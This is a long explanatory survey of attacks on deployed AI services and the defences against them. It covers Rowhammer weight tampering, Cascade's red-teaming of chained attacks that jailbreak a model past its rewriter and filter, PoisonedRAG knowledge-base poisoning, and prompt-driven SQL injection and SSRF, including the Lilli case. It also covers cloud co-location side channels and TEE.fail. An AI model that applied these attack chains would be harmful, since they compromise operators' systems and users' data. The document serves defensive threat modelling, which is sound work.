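The practical risk depends on how many operators leave the route open. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that an internet scan found about 51,000 management devices responding to a common protocol. After the security researcher HD Moore disclosed new flaws, the share of internet-facing devices that attackers could trivially exploit rose from about 8% to 21%. On the internal networks he studied, it rose from about 12% to one in three. These figures cover servers of all kinds and don't show how many run AI models with the necessary protections turned off.

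### Protecting weights and checking them

Error correction is the most readily available defence against Rowhammer on these GPUs. In the GPUHammer experiments, it used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered affected cards with error correction off by default.

Error correction does not help against an attacker who uses ordinary memory writes, as Eclypsium did. The hardware calculates new check data for every write, so the altered weights look valid. To stop such writes, operators need to restrict which devices can reach the memory and keep management components off networks outsiders can enter.

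Operators can also prevent attackers from sharing memory banks with their victims. Lin and colleagues point to two Nvidia features that do this. One gives each customer a separate part of the GPU's memory, and the other assigns whole GPUs to a single protected virtual machine. This makes sharing less flexible, which can leave expensive hardware idle. Giving each customer a whole GPU also doesn't protect an operator who runs untrusted code on it, because GPUBreach works without a second customer.

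Integrity checks detect changes to the weights rather than prevent them. The simplest is a range check. A flip in the top exponent bit can turn a weight near zero into one in the thousands, which stands out if the rest of the layer lies between −2 and 2. But −123 is a normal value for an 8-bit weight, so a range check may miss a flip that produces it.

A checksum can catch this kind of change. Take four weights, 5, −3, 12 and 7, whose sum is 21. If the first becomes −123, the sum falls to −107 and the check fails. An attacker who knows about a simple sum can get around it by also flipping the top bit of −3, which becomes 125. The sum is then

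$$-123 + 125 + 12 + 7 = 21,$$

and the check passes. A cryptographic hash avoids this weakness because an attacker can't practically find a second set of weights with the same hash, but it takes more computation.

The more often the operator runs any such check, the more GPU time it takes. A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights occupies about 7 GB, so a GPU that reads 700 GB per second needs 10 milliseconds to read all the weights once. Generating a token for a single user also requires reading nearly all of them, so a check before every token could roughly double the response time. A check every ten seconds would take about 0.1% of the GPU's time, plus time for the check's own computation, but the model could give corrupted answers for up to ten seconds before the check detected the change.

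Lin and colleagues also mention honeypot neurons, which are decoys that look like good targets to an attacker ranking the bits, so the operator needs to watch only a small part of the model closely. This defence depends on the attacker ranking the bits, so it would offer little protection against random flips like those in GPUHammer.

The attacker also must not be able to change the reference values or the program that compares the weights with them. Someone who controls the GPU's memory might change a checksum stored there to match the altered weights. Even a well-protected check of the weights would miss GPUBreach's change to the arithmetic library, so operators would also have to verify the code in memory.

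## Chaining attacks across multi-component AI services

Many commercial assistants are compound AI systems, which combine several models with ordinary software. *Cascade* (Banerjee et al.) describes a typical one. A query rewriter first clarifies the user's request and adds context. A retrieval step then attaches relevant documents from a database. Next, a language model acting as an agent splits the task into parts and calls tools, such as a calendar or a program that runs code. Another model combines the results into a reply, and a filter model, or guardrail, checks for harmful content.

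### What the extra components block and what they add

In this arrangement, an outsider can't send text directly to the inner models. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse, depend on an exact sequence of tokens that the rewriter may change by paraphrasing. The filter can also stop harmful requests. In one test in *Cascade*, a filter model blocked 63% of those that the main model had failed to refuse. The main model had only about a billion parameters, and a more capable one might have left fewer harmful requests for the filter to catch.

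Other attacks run into similar obstacles. Some services check replies against outside sources, which can catch a false statement planted in the database. The components may also run on different machines, so an attacker who shares hardware with one of them learns little about the rest.

But each component brings its own software, and any of it may contain a flaw. Suppose a service has ten components, each with an independent 5% chance of an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is

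$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The connections between components create risks too. A language model can turn a user's text into a database query or a web request. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the underlying weakness is usually in the component that accepts this output without checking it, rather than in the model.

### How Cascade searches for chains

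Cascade is a framework for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its operator's permission to find weaknesses before anyone else does. It takes three inputs:

- The attacker's goal, expressed as the property the attack would violate. The options are confidentiality, integrity, safety, availability and authorization.
- The attacker's capability, using the remote, privileged and hardware classes described earlier.
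- The pipeline, meaning the components of the service and how they connect.

The framework draws on known attack steps from three layers. Banerjee and colleagues gathered 100 papers on algorithmic attacks and 100 entries from CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. They also included hardware attacks but don't say how many. They sorted the steps by the property each one violates.

Trying every combination would take too long. With 100 steps in each of three layers, there would be a million ways to choose one from each, before considering their order. Cascade therefore starts with an abstract sequence of vulnerability types, such as a flaw that gives write access followed by a poisoning attack. It then looks for specific attacks that fit the components in use and tests the resulting chains on the pipeline. A language model guides the search, using the result of each failed attempt to pick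 an alternative until a chain works or time runs out. The search can also use one step to increase the attacker's capability for the next.

If Cascade finds a chain, the operator can break it by fixing any one step, and so can choose the cheapest fix. If it finds nothing before the time limit, the system could still be vulnerable, because the collection contains only known attacks and the search covers only some of their combinations. The paper gives examples of chains but doesn't compare Cascade with human testers or a simpler search, so it is hard to say how good the search is.

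### Gaining write access to a knowledge database

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) attaches retrieved documents to a request. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who can add a few texts to the database can choose the model's answer to a particular question. Each text must resemble the question closely enough for the service to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to the attacker's false answer. Adding five texts per target question to a database of about 2.7 million succeeded 97% of the time on one set of questions.

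The attack requires little knowledge of the system. In its black-box version, the attacker can't see the texts already in the database, query the language model or examine the retrieval software. The demanding assumption is that the attacker can add texts to the database. Anyone can try to edit Wikipedia, but outsiders can't normally add documents to a company's internal files.

In their survey, Banerjee and colleagues propose gaining this access through the SQL injection mentioned earlier. As a specific example, *Cascade* names a flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for building such services. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, a crafted prompt could exploit this flaw to create, change or delete database entries without authorization.

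The two steps may be harder to combine than the paper suggests. The flaw affects one class in LangChain version 0.2.5. That class works with graph databases, which store facts as linked nodes, while PoisonedRAG targets collections of texts that the service searches by similarity. The combination works only if the flaw gives access to the data from which the service retrieves its answers. NIST scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, while the organisation that reported it gave it 4.9 and assumed that the attacker needs local access.

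No one has published a test of this whole chain, so it remains theoretical. The abstract of *Cascade* lists an attack through a knowledge database among its demonstrations, but the paper describes the SQL injection chain in only one paragraph and reports no success rate for it.

#### Evidence for the first step

There is better evidence that SQL injection can give an attacker write access. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) tested web applications built with LangChain and found them highly susceptible to prompts that produced malicious database commands. It found the problem across the seven language models it evaluated.

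CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that in 2026 the security company's automated agent found an SQL injection flaw in Lilli, the consulting firm's internal assistant, which was in daily use. Within two hours, the agent could read and write to the production database, which held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. An attacker could therefore have changed the assistant's behaviour without altering the model.

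CodeWall says it only verified the flaws, so nobody measured how altered prompts would have affected Lilli's answers. The agent also found 3.68 million passages used for retrieval, but CodeWall describes these only as readable, and read access alone would not be enough to poison them.

CodeWall sells this kind of testing and did not publish the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can't confirm every figure, as D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak*. He considers the general account credible and classifies the case as an ordinary software failure that reached an AI system. McKinsey said it fixed the problems within hours and that an outside investigation found no evidence of unauthorized access to client data.

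#### Evidence for the second step

Even with write access, the attacker may not control the answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 poisoning attacks on standard question sets, then repeated the tests after expanding the databases with more texts that contained correct answers. The table shows how often two of the attacks produced the false answer.

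| Question set | Database | PoisonedRAG (black-box) | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 62% | 88% |
| Natural Questions | More correct texts | 11% | 50% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 81% | 99% |
| HotpotQA | More correct texts | 20% | 47% |

The extra texts competed with the poisoned ones for retrieval. On Natural Questions, a measure of how accurately the service retrieved PoisonedRAG's texts fell from 0.96 to 0.48. The poisoned texts that were still retrieved also had to outweigh correct texts in the same prompt.

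Zou and colleagues reported their 97% on Natural Questions too. The same attack has succeeded 97%, 62% or 11% of the time depending on the test, so an operator can't assume that any one of these figures applies to their own service. The first step of the chain might also change the rate, because PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker can only add texts, but an attacker with full write access could delete the correct ones.

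### Marking where each layer begins

In their survey, Banerjee and colleagues also propose using a compromised software package to improve the timing attacks described earlier, which recover a model's architecture from the hardware it runs on. These attacks are less accurate when the attacker can't tell where one layer ends and the next begins, and they suggest that the package could mark those boundaries.

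The victim would install the package through its usual software suppliers. The package would trigger an interrupt at the start of each layer, and the attacker's program, running on the same hardware, would detect the interrupt and restart its timer. This would be a covert channel rather than a side channel, because the package would leak information deliberately.

Suppose two neighbouring layers take 3 and 5 milliseconds. An attacker who places the boundary half a millisecond too late will measure 3.5 and 4.5 and may misjudge the size of both layers. A marker removes that error. It also lets the attacker line up repeated recordings and average them. If random noise in one recording is 0.4 milliseconds, averaging 100 recordings reduces it to about 0.04, provided the attacker measures the same layer each time. According to the survey, a compromised scheduler could also place the victim on a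 machine with only the attacker's program, which would remove interference from other customers.

Banerjee and colleagues did not build this attack or estimate how much accuracy it would gain. The attacker also might not need it, because a package that runs inside the victim's software might be able to read the architecture, or even the weights, and send them over the network. *Cascade* describes a malicious package that does something similar with users' queries. Timing markers would be useful mainly when the package runs in a restricted environment that blocks network connections or access to the model's files, since the package could still signal through the shared hardware.

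Operators can try to stop the attack at its first step by checking who published a package, removing packages they don't need, and testing whether the published source code produces the same program. These measures would also protect against a package that steals the model directly.

### What a multiplied success rate means

In the main case study in *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues combined a software flaw, a memory fault and a jailbreak to obtain harmful answers from a service with a query rewriter and a filter. For one version of the attack, they calculated a success rate of about 65%:

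$$0.973 \times 0.82 \times 0.82 \approx 0.65.$$

The first factor is the reliability of the memory fault, the second is the share of harmful requests that then passed the filter, and the third is the share for which the jailbreak worked. The paper's other versions give between 57% and 77%.

None of these figures is a measured rate for the whole attack. The 0.973 comes from a separate Rowhammer study on different targets. The filter figure comes from a test in which 41 of 50 prompts passed. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 90%.

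#### When multiplication is valid

For three steps $A$, $B$ and $C$, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B).$$

The second term is the success rate of $B$ when $A$ has worked, and the third is the success rate of $C$ when both have worked. Multiplying rates from separate tests gives the same answer only if success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next.

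Suppose the filter and jailbreak tests had used the same 50 prompts, with 41 successes in each. If the same nine prompts failed both tests, 41 prompts (82%) would pass both. If no prompt failed both tests, only 32 (64%) would pass both. If the failures were independent, the expected rate would be about 67%. With the memory fault included, the whole attack would succeed between 62% and 80% of the time.

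That range assumes each step works as well in the full attack as it did alone, which may not be true. The jailbreak adds text to the request, which might make the filter more or less likely to block it, and Banerjee and colleagues don't say whether they included this text when they tested the filter. They also created the text using a model whose weights they could read. An attacker targeting a proprietary model would have to rely on text created on another model transferring to it, which could lower the third factor.

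#### Steps missing from the product

The calculation leaves out two other steps. The attacker has to get past the query rewriter and run a program on the same physical machine as the filter. If these steps succeeded 90% and 50% of the time (figures invented for the example), the overall rate would fall from 65% to 29%.

Repeating an attack could raise its overall chance of success. An attack with a 29% chance of success would work at least once in five independent attempts about 82% of the time. But if a particular request always fails at a filter, repeating it won't help. Failed attempts may also crash a component or alert the operator.

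A direct test would run the complete attack many times on one system and count how many attempts get through each step. If 90 out of 100 attempts pass the first step, 60 of those pass the second and 45 of those pass the third, the overall success rate is 45%. The operator can also see that the second step stopped the most attempts.

### Chains tested on running systems

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a complete chain in software. They built TicketOracle, a web application whose language model can use tools to send web requests. The attack was server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into making a request for the attacker, often to an internal address that the attacker can't reach. The chain starts with text that influences the model and ends with the server sending the request.

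The researchers tried five scenarios with seven language models. The application allowed the attack, but its success depended heavily on the model. An operator who replaces the model would therefore need to repeat the test, even if the other software stays the same. Because the researchers designed TicketOracle to test this attack, the results don't show how common the weakness is in commercial services.

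Some of the hardware attacks in earlier sections, including GPUBreach and the score-reading attack by Coqueret and Sentieys, also ran from start to finish, but they targeted a single model or machine with no rewriter, retrieval database or filter. TicketOracle and the attack on Lilli involved several components but no hardware step. The Lilli case shows that the database was reachable, but it is a single success with no count of failed attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

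## What a threat model for a deployed AI service should assume

An operator writing a threat model decides which attackers to plan for, what each can access and what each already knows. Most of the experiments above start with the attacker already on the right machine or holding the right device. The operator also needs to know how often attackers can get that access, and whether those who do would choose a side channel over a simpler attack.

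### The price of a place beside the victim

Attackers can get their program onto the same physical machine as a chosen victim's, even though cloud customers usually can't choose their machine and a large data centre has thousands. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found this "surprisingly simple and cheap" on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It has since become harder because data centres have grown and providers now widely use virtual private clouds, which separate customers' networks and hinder the older network-based ways of locating a neighbour.

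Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, tried again on Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform where the customer supplies a program and the provider decides how many copies to run and where. In three US data centres, the attacker always shared a machine with at least one copy of the victim's program, and shared machines with 61% to 100% of the copies. In the largest data centre, the researchers saw at least 1,702 machines and occupied 904 of them at once, for an estimated $23.

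Those 904 machines are 53% of the ones they saw. If a victim ran one copy on a random machine, the attacker would reach it about half the time. With three copies on separate random machines, the chance of reaching at least one is about

$$1 - 0.47^3 \approx 0.90.$$

Every copy of a service normally runs the same model, so an attacker who wants the architecture needs to reach only one copy. A popular service running on many machines is therefore easier to reach than a small one.

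In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) placed programs from different accounts on the same machine in Microsoft's Azure Functions, so Google is not the only provider affected. They explain that placement is predictable because schedulers reuse machines in regular patterns to save start-up time.

Reading the shared cache is harder. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon's security white paper for its main cloud service dismisses Prime+Probe as impractical. Zhao and colleagues found that noise from other customers on Cloud Run made existing methods of preparing the attack 10 to 24 times slower. Full preparation would have taken at least 14.6 hours, but a program on such a platform may stay on one machine for only minutes. Their own methods took 2.4 minutes. Once their program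 was running on the same machine as the victim's, they needed about 19 seconds to recover a median of 81% of the bits of a secret number used in a digital signature.

That victim was cryptographic code, not a neural network. Two of the researchers, Fletcher and Torrellas, had also worked on *Cache Telepathy*. The cloud study did not repeat that attack, but it helps show which earlier results could carry over. Clouds disable memory sharing between customers, so neither Flush+Reload nor DeepRecon in its published form works there. Prime+Probe remains available, and in the workstation tests it left 512 candidates for ResNet-50 on one library and far too many to search on the other.

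At the prices used earlier, training those 512 candidates would cost about $74,000, over 3,000 times the $23 for placement. Because placement is so cheap, an operator shouldn't count on the size of the data centre for protection. The attacker's main expense is turning a partial leak into something useful afterwards. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* that cloud vendors nevertheless remained sceptical about both co-location and noise.

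### Shared GPUs and purchased devices

Most large models run on GPUs, but none of these placement studies put an attacker on the victim's GPU. An attacker can take turns with the victim on a GPU only if the provider lets two customers use the same card. An operator can find out by asking the provider, or rule it out by renting the whole card. Other customers' programs may still run on the host's CPU, so the threat model needs to consider that too.

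The operator should assume that the attacker has physical access to edge devices such as cameras and cars, since anyone can buy one, keep it for months and open it.

Radio attacks fall between these cases. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes a scenario in which someone walks down a hallway with ModelSpy's equipment in a backpack. This fairly describes the risk in an office, but the accuracy tests used consumer graphics cards, so they don't support the headline's claim about servers.

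### When the attacker already controls the host

An attacker who controls the host computer can usually copy the weights directly from memory. Timing a cache or measuring power would then be slower and reveal only a small part of what they could already read.

The earlier notation can express this objection. Let $D(A)$ be everything an attacker with access $A$ can read directly. A side channel that leaks $L$ adds only

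$$L \setminus D(A).$$

On an ordinary server, $D(A)$ for an administrator already includes the architecture, the weights and the users' requests, so a side channel adds nothing. The same is true of an outsider who reaches memory through a management component, as Eclypsium did. A threat model that gives the attacker administrator rights should address this direct access before cache timing.

The objection fails when $D(A)$ is small:

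- An ordinary customer on a shared machine can't read the neighbour's memory. The cache leak gives them information that the operating system would refuse them.
- An administrator of a machine with encrypted memory can copy the data but not understand it. Patterns in the encrypted data may still leak. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights this way.
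- The owner of a locked device may have no working debug port and no way to read its storage. They can still measure its emissions, as in the attacks on microcontrollers and Jetson boards.
- Someone watching the network controls neither end of the connection, and learns about a conversation only from packet sizes and times.

The first case is less secure than it looks on vulnerable GPUs, where GPUThor showed that an ordinary customer may be able to take over the host. An attacker who can do that would have little need for a side channel. But TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that GPUThor forced a GPU reset about every two hours on an A6000 with error correction on, and that the card marked itself as due for replacement within a day. An operator who monitors hardware errors should notice the attack. Watching a cache produces no such errors, so a patient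 attacker might prefer it even though it is less powerful.

### What trusted execution environments protect

Trusted execution environments are the main defense against an attacker who controls the host. They encrypt and isolate the workload, and they provide attestation, a signed report from the hardware of what it is running. A company can check this report before it sends its weights to a machine that someone else owns. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the current Intel, AMD and Nvidia features are meant to protect the confidentiality and integrity of entire virtual machines or GPUs.

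This protection covers stored data and the identity of the program. It doesn't hide how long a layer takes, how much power the chip draws or how large each encrypted reply is. A model inside a protected machine answers queries as usual, so adversarial inputs and model extraction through the interface still work.

#### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the encryption by watching the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Their equipment used second-hand parts and cost under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 estimated in earlier work. They tested the attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5 memory.

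The attack exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't decrypt the value but can tell when it appears again. The program that signs Intel's attestation reports looks up numbers in a table, in an order that depends on its secret key. The researchers worked out the key by matching repeated encrypted values to entries in the table.

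They could then sign false reports for any machine. They passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a different computer while running AI workloads with no protection. For a model's owner, this is worse than a leak of the architecture, because an owner who trusts a false report may send the decryption key for the weights to a machine whose operator can read everything.

The attack requires both physical access to the server and control of the host's software, which a dishonest data-centre operator would have. A customer renting space next door has neither. Chuang and colleagues say the device observes a single memory channel, on a machine that needs 16 for these features, so they changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. The Hacker News, however, reported in October 2025 that the device could inspect all memory traffic in a DDR5 server.

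Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from their products' security guarantees. Intel has indicated that a processor update can't change the encryption. The researchers recommend checking that the machine is in a trusted data centre, or accepting only named processors in secure places. Both remedies require some trust in the operator, which many customers hoped to avoid.

Deterministic encryption was a compromise that allowed more memory to be encrypted. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided the problem but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, so the older design would have been of little use for it.

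#### Do these environments lack integrity protection?

*Cascade* (Banerjee et al.) states that Intel TDX, AMD SEV and Nvidia's confidential computing lack data integrity protection, and so can't stop bit flips and similar tampering. This claim is too broad, because "integrity" can mean two things.

One meaning is that the host's software can't change protected memory. AMD claims this protection for SEV-SNP, the later version of SEV, in a white paper whose title includes the phrase "integrity protection". The protection exists but has had flaws. Unmitigated Risk's timeline describes CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity.

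The other meaning is that the processor detects when stored bits have changed by physical means, such as Rowhammer or a device on the memory connection. Chuang and colleagues largely support the claim in this sense. They say that the move to server processors removed the memory encryption engine's integrity guarantees and its protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old encrypted value. Their account covers Intel and AMD memory and doesn't establish whether the same is true of Nvidia's GPUs.

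Encryption without a physical integrity check still changes what an attacker can do. TDX encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and flipping one encrypted bit turns the whole block into random data when the processor decrypts it. An attacker can no longer change a chosen weight by a chosen amount. But a block holds eight 16-bit weights, and each random replacement has an even chance of a 1 in its top exponent bit, the one that did so much damage in GPUHammer. The chance that at least one of the eight has it is

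$$1 - 0.5^8 \approx 99.6\%.$$

Encryption alone would therefore make subtle changes very difficult, while leaving the model open to crude sabotage.

### What real attackers have been seen to do

Even if a composed attack is possible, attackers may have easier options. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined about 9,000 pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

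In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams that came first and third both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Most research counts only queries, which leaves out the attacker's time.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that threat models should count all the resources that both attackers and defenders need, because an attacker will choose the route that requires the least. This makes some composed attacks much less attractive, since they need expertise in both hardware and machine learning. They also describe Facebook's spam detection, where several layers of rules and models act together and the outcome arrives after a delay. An attacker who knew one model's architecture would still not know how to get past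 the other layers.

Their evidence is limited, as they acknowledge. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The search also predates the current generation of AI services. Side-channel attacks are especially likely to be missing from such a database, because a victim may never find out that another user of the same machine has extracted its model's architecture.

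More recent papers repeat the argument for particular fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't normally query a network intrusion detector or see its gradients, and that simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy as a gradient-based attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. Gradient-based tests can therefore still be informative about attackers who don't use gradients.

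The argument also has little bearing on leaks that involve no adversarial input. An eavesdropper who classifies conversations by packet size never computes the victim model's gradient and needs only an ordinary computer on a network that carries the traffic.

Researchers or security companies carried out all the composed attacks described in the earlier sections. The attack on Lilli reached a production system, but CodeWall was testing the system's security. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly notes that academics had shown many supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning to be possible, sometimes against live products, but that it was unclear who would want to carry them out. Such cases are good evidence that a weakness exists, but they reveal little about how often criminals use it.

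### From a laboratory victim to a large service

The typical victim in these experiments is a small image classifier that runs alone on one device. Apruzzese and colleagues say this is because researchers struggle to find commercial systems they are allowed to attack and to build realistic copies. A large language model service differs in ways that weaken some leaks and create others.

One difference is that a deployed service batches requests. In the matrix multiplications described earlier, a language model's $m$ is the number of tokens it processes at once, across all the requests in the batch. If 20 users are each waiting for their next token, $m = 20$, and a moment later it may be 35. An observer can't learn anything stable about the model from that number. But the weights fix $k$ and $n$, which stay the same from batch to batch, so batching doesn't hide those parts of the design.

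Large models also run on many GPUs. If a provider splits a layer's 8,192 output columns evenly among eight GPUs, someone watching one GPU would measure 1,024 and would have to know about the split to recover the true width. If the provider also places different layers on different machines, the same observer sees only some of the layers. Banerjee and colleagues list distribution as an obstacle to hardware attacks, along with co-location and the coarseness of power measurements.

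Mixed workloads also make attacks harder. A server may switch between several models, or between reading long prompts and generating single tokens, so two recordings may not show the same computation. Many laboratory attacks succeeded only because they averaged recordings, which works here only if the attacker can first sort the recordings by computation.

A large service still isn't immune, because kernel timings and memory traffic depend on the model's design and a determined attacker could collect more data. But an operator shouldn't use a 97.6% result on one consumer card as an estimate for a cluster.

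The gap is much smaller for users' privacy. Production services have shared batches, shared prompt caches and streamed replies, which a model running alone in a laboratory lacks. Microsoft tested its topic detector on the traffic of commercial chatbots. The evidence about exposing users of the largest services is therefore fairly strong, though the evidence about stealing models is weakest for those services.

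### Recording both knowledge and access

The standard frameworks each cover part of this. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box by what they know. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogues what real attackers do at each stage of a break-in, and its companion ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. A survey by Banerjee and colleagues sorts hardware and software attacks on AI into ATT&CK's stages, from reconnaissance through privilege escalation to impact.

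An attacker might rent space on the same machine as a service, learn the model's architecture from the cache and then craft adversarial inputs. In NIST's terms, this attacker goes from black-box to grey-box, but the labels don't show how. ATT&CK divides the attack into stages, with finding the right machine under reconnaissance and reading the cache under a later stage. The stages show the operator where to intervene, but not how much the attacker knows about the model by the end. A threat model for composed attacks needs both the stages and the attacker's knowledge, and should note which steps change that knowledge.

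The threat model should also specify whom each party has to trust. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish the hardware manufacturer, the owner of the platform, the owners of the model, of its training data and of the users' inputs, and the developers of third-party software. A protected virtual machine reduces the trust that a model's owner must place in the platform's owner. It does not protect against a dishonest hardware manufacturer, and users still have to trust whoever runs the model inside it.

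Actual deployments are often more restrictive than researchers assume. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system that gave third parties what they would need for white-box adversarial inputs, while 34.6% described one open to black-box attacks. About 16% reported a limit below 100 queries and another 16% reported no limit, but under 5% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range required by most of the black-box attacks the paper compares.

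These figures describe the access that companies intended to give. A side channel adds to that access, so the survey doesn't show how many of the systems were open to a composed attack. The survey also predates the spread of many current assistants, and the researchers did not seek out people who only used services like ChatGPT.

### Whether to treat the architecture as public

Security engineers generally design systems to remain safe even if an attacker knows everything except a short secret key. A company can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a leaked model architecture requires new training, so there is good reason not to rely on the architecture staying secret.

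Many architectures are also public. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned third-party models. For those systems, the attacker only has to work out which public model the company started from.

There are reasonable arguments for assuming a less knowledgeable attacker. Testing with knowledge that few attackers have can make a system look worse than it is, and money spent responding to the results can't be spent on more likely problems. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still worthwhile, because such attackers are more common. For a frontier language model, knowing only the architecture is of little use to an attacker who can't afford to train a surrogate.

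These arguments concern how to spend a budget more than how to run a test. An operator can measure how well the system holds up against someone who knows the architecture, then decide separately how likely such a person is. Suppose reconnaissance succeeds with probability $q$. If $s_1$ is the success rate of an attack with the architecture and $s_0$ the rate without it, the overall rate is

$$q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0 = s_0 + q\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

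DeepSniffer's test on ResNet-18 gives $s_1 = 75.9\%$. The value of $s_0$ depends on which surrogates the attacker would have used otherwise.

| Chance of learning the architecture ($q$) | Mixed surrogates ($s_0$ = 14.6%) | DenseNet surrogates ($s_0$ = 25.5%) | ResNet surrogates ($s_0$ = 43%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% | 25.5% | 43.0% |
| 10% | 20.7% | 30.5% | 46.3% |
| 50% | 45.3% | 50.7% | 59.5% |
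| 90% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 72.6% |

When the chance $q$ of successful reconnaissance is 10%, the leak adds between three and six percentage points. Guessing the right model family adds far more. An attacker who switches from DenseNet to ResNet surrogates gains 17.5 points without any leak, as much as a DenseNet attacker would gain if $q$ were 35%. An operator who tests only with badly chosen surrogates will therefore underestimate the risk, even if nobody attacks the hardware.

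Nobody has measured $q$ for a commercial service. It is the product of the probabilities of several steps. If an attacker had a 90% chance of reaching the machine, a 50% chance of reading the signal there and a 40% chance of turning it into a working surrogate (invented figures), $q$ would be 18%. If the attacker used DenseNet surrogates whenever the side channel failed, the overall success rate would be about 35%. The formula assumes that the victims that leak most easily are no easier or harder to fool than the others, and the two success rates it uses come from a single victim network.

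A leak can help an attacker less when attacks without one already work well. In the August 2026 tests of vision-language models, attacks using only public surrogates succeeded on 81.2% of images against Gemini 3.7 Flash, so perfect knowledge of the architecture could add at most 18.8 points by that lenient measure.

On balance, testers should treat the architecture as public, but the operator should not publish it without a reason. Testing this way takes little more effort than testing with ordinary surrogates, and the result stays valid if someone later discovers a better side channel. Secrecy may slow an attacker, but an estimate of how much would depend on $q$, the number the operator knows least about.

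### Three worked threat models

The table applies this to three common deployments. The entries are starting points, since the value of the model and the harm from a wrong answer vary between services.

| | Edge device | Model on shared cloud hardware | Large provider's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible access | Long physical possession of at least one unit | An unprivileged program on the same host, and on the same GPU if the provider shares cards | Queries from many accounts, and a view of encrypted traffic |
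| Knowledge to treat as public | The architecture now, and the weights eventually | The architecture, the software libraries and any public base model | Everything the interface returns, and any public encoder or base model |
| Tests to run | White-box adversarial inputs, including whether one unit's work transfers to the others | Adversarial inputs from surrogates with the same architecture, and recovery from corrupted weights | Adversarial inputs from public surrogates, topic detection on the service's own traffic, and leaks between accounts |
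| First defences to fund | Checks outside the device, a different secret for each unit, and a way to replace the model | Unshared hosts and GPUs, error correction, and checks on the weights | Padding, separate caches and batch isolation, and strict control of databases and management networks |

#### An edge device

An expensive attack on a device can still be profitable, because the attacker can spread the cost over every unit sold. If a laboratory spends $50,000 (an invented figure) to extract a model from one camera and the result works on 100,000 cameras, the attack costs 50 cents per camera. Making the first extraction more expensive helps, but making its result less useful on other units may help more.

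An operator should therefore avoid designs in which the model's secrecy is the only safeguard. For instance, a face-recognition door lock could have a server confirm unusual entries. Memory encryption and masking are justified when the weights themselves are valuable. When the main danger is a wrong answer, the operator should run the white-box test first, because it may show that the attacker doesn't need the exact weights.

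#### A model on shared cloud hardware

In this case, side channels add the most to what an attacker could otherwise learn. *Cascade* (Banerjee et al.) also assumes this kind of attacker, who is on the same physical machine but has no administrator rights.

The simplest defence is not to share hardware with other customers. Shao and colleagues put the cheapest dedicated CPU servers at $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, over ten times as much as running the same workload on a serverless platform. They call this prohibitive, and it may be for a small application, but about $4,000 to $5,300 a year is modest for a company whose model cost far more to train. Dedicated GPUs cost much more. Shao and colleagues also propose a scheduler, Double-Dip, that would partly separate customers without giving each one a whole machine.

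A dedicated server keeps other tenants off the machine, but the provider's own staff can still access it. If the operator doesn't trust them, the next step is to use a trusted execution environment and check where the machine is located. An operator who does trust the provider can treat TEE.fail as a low priority.

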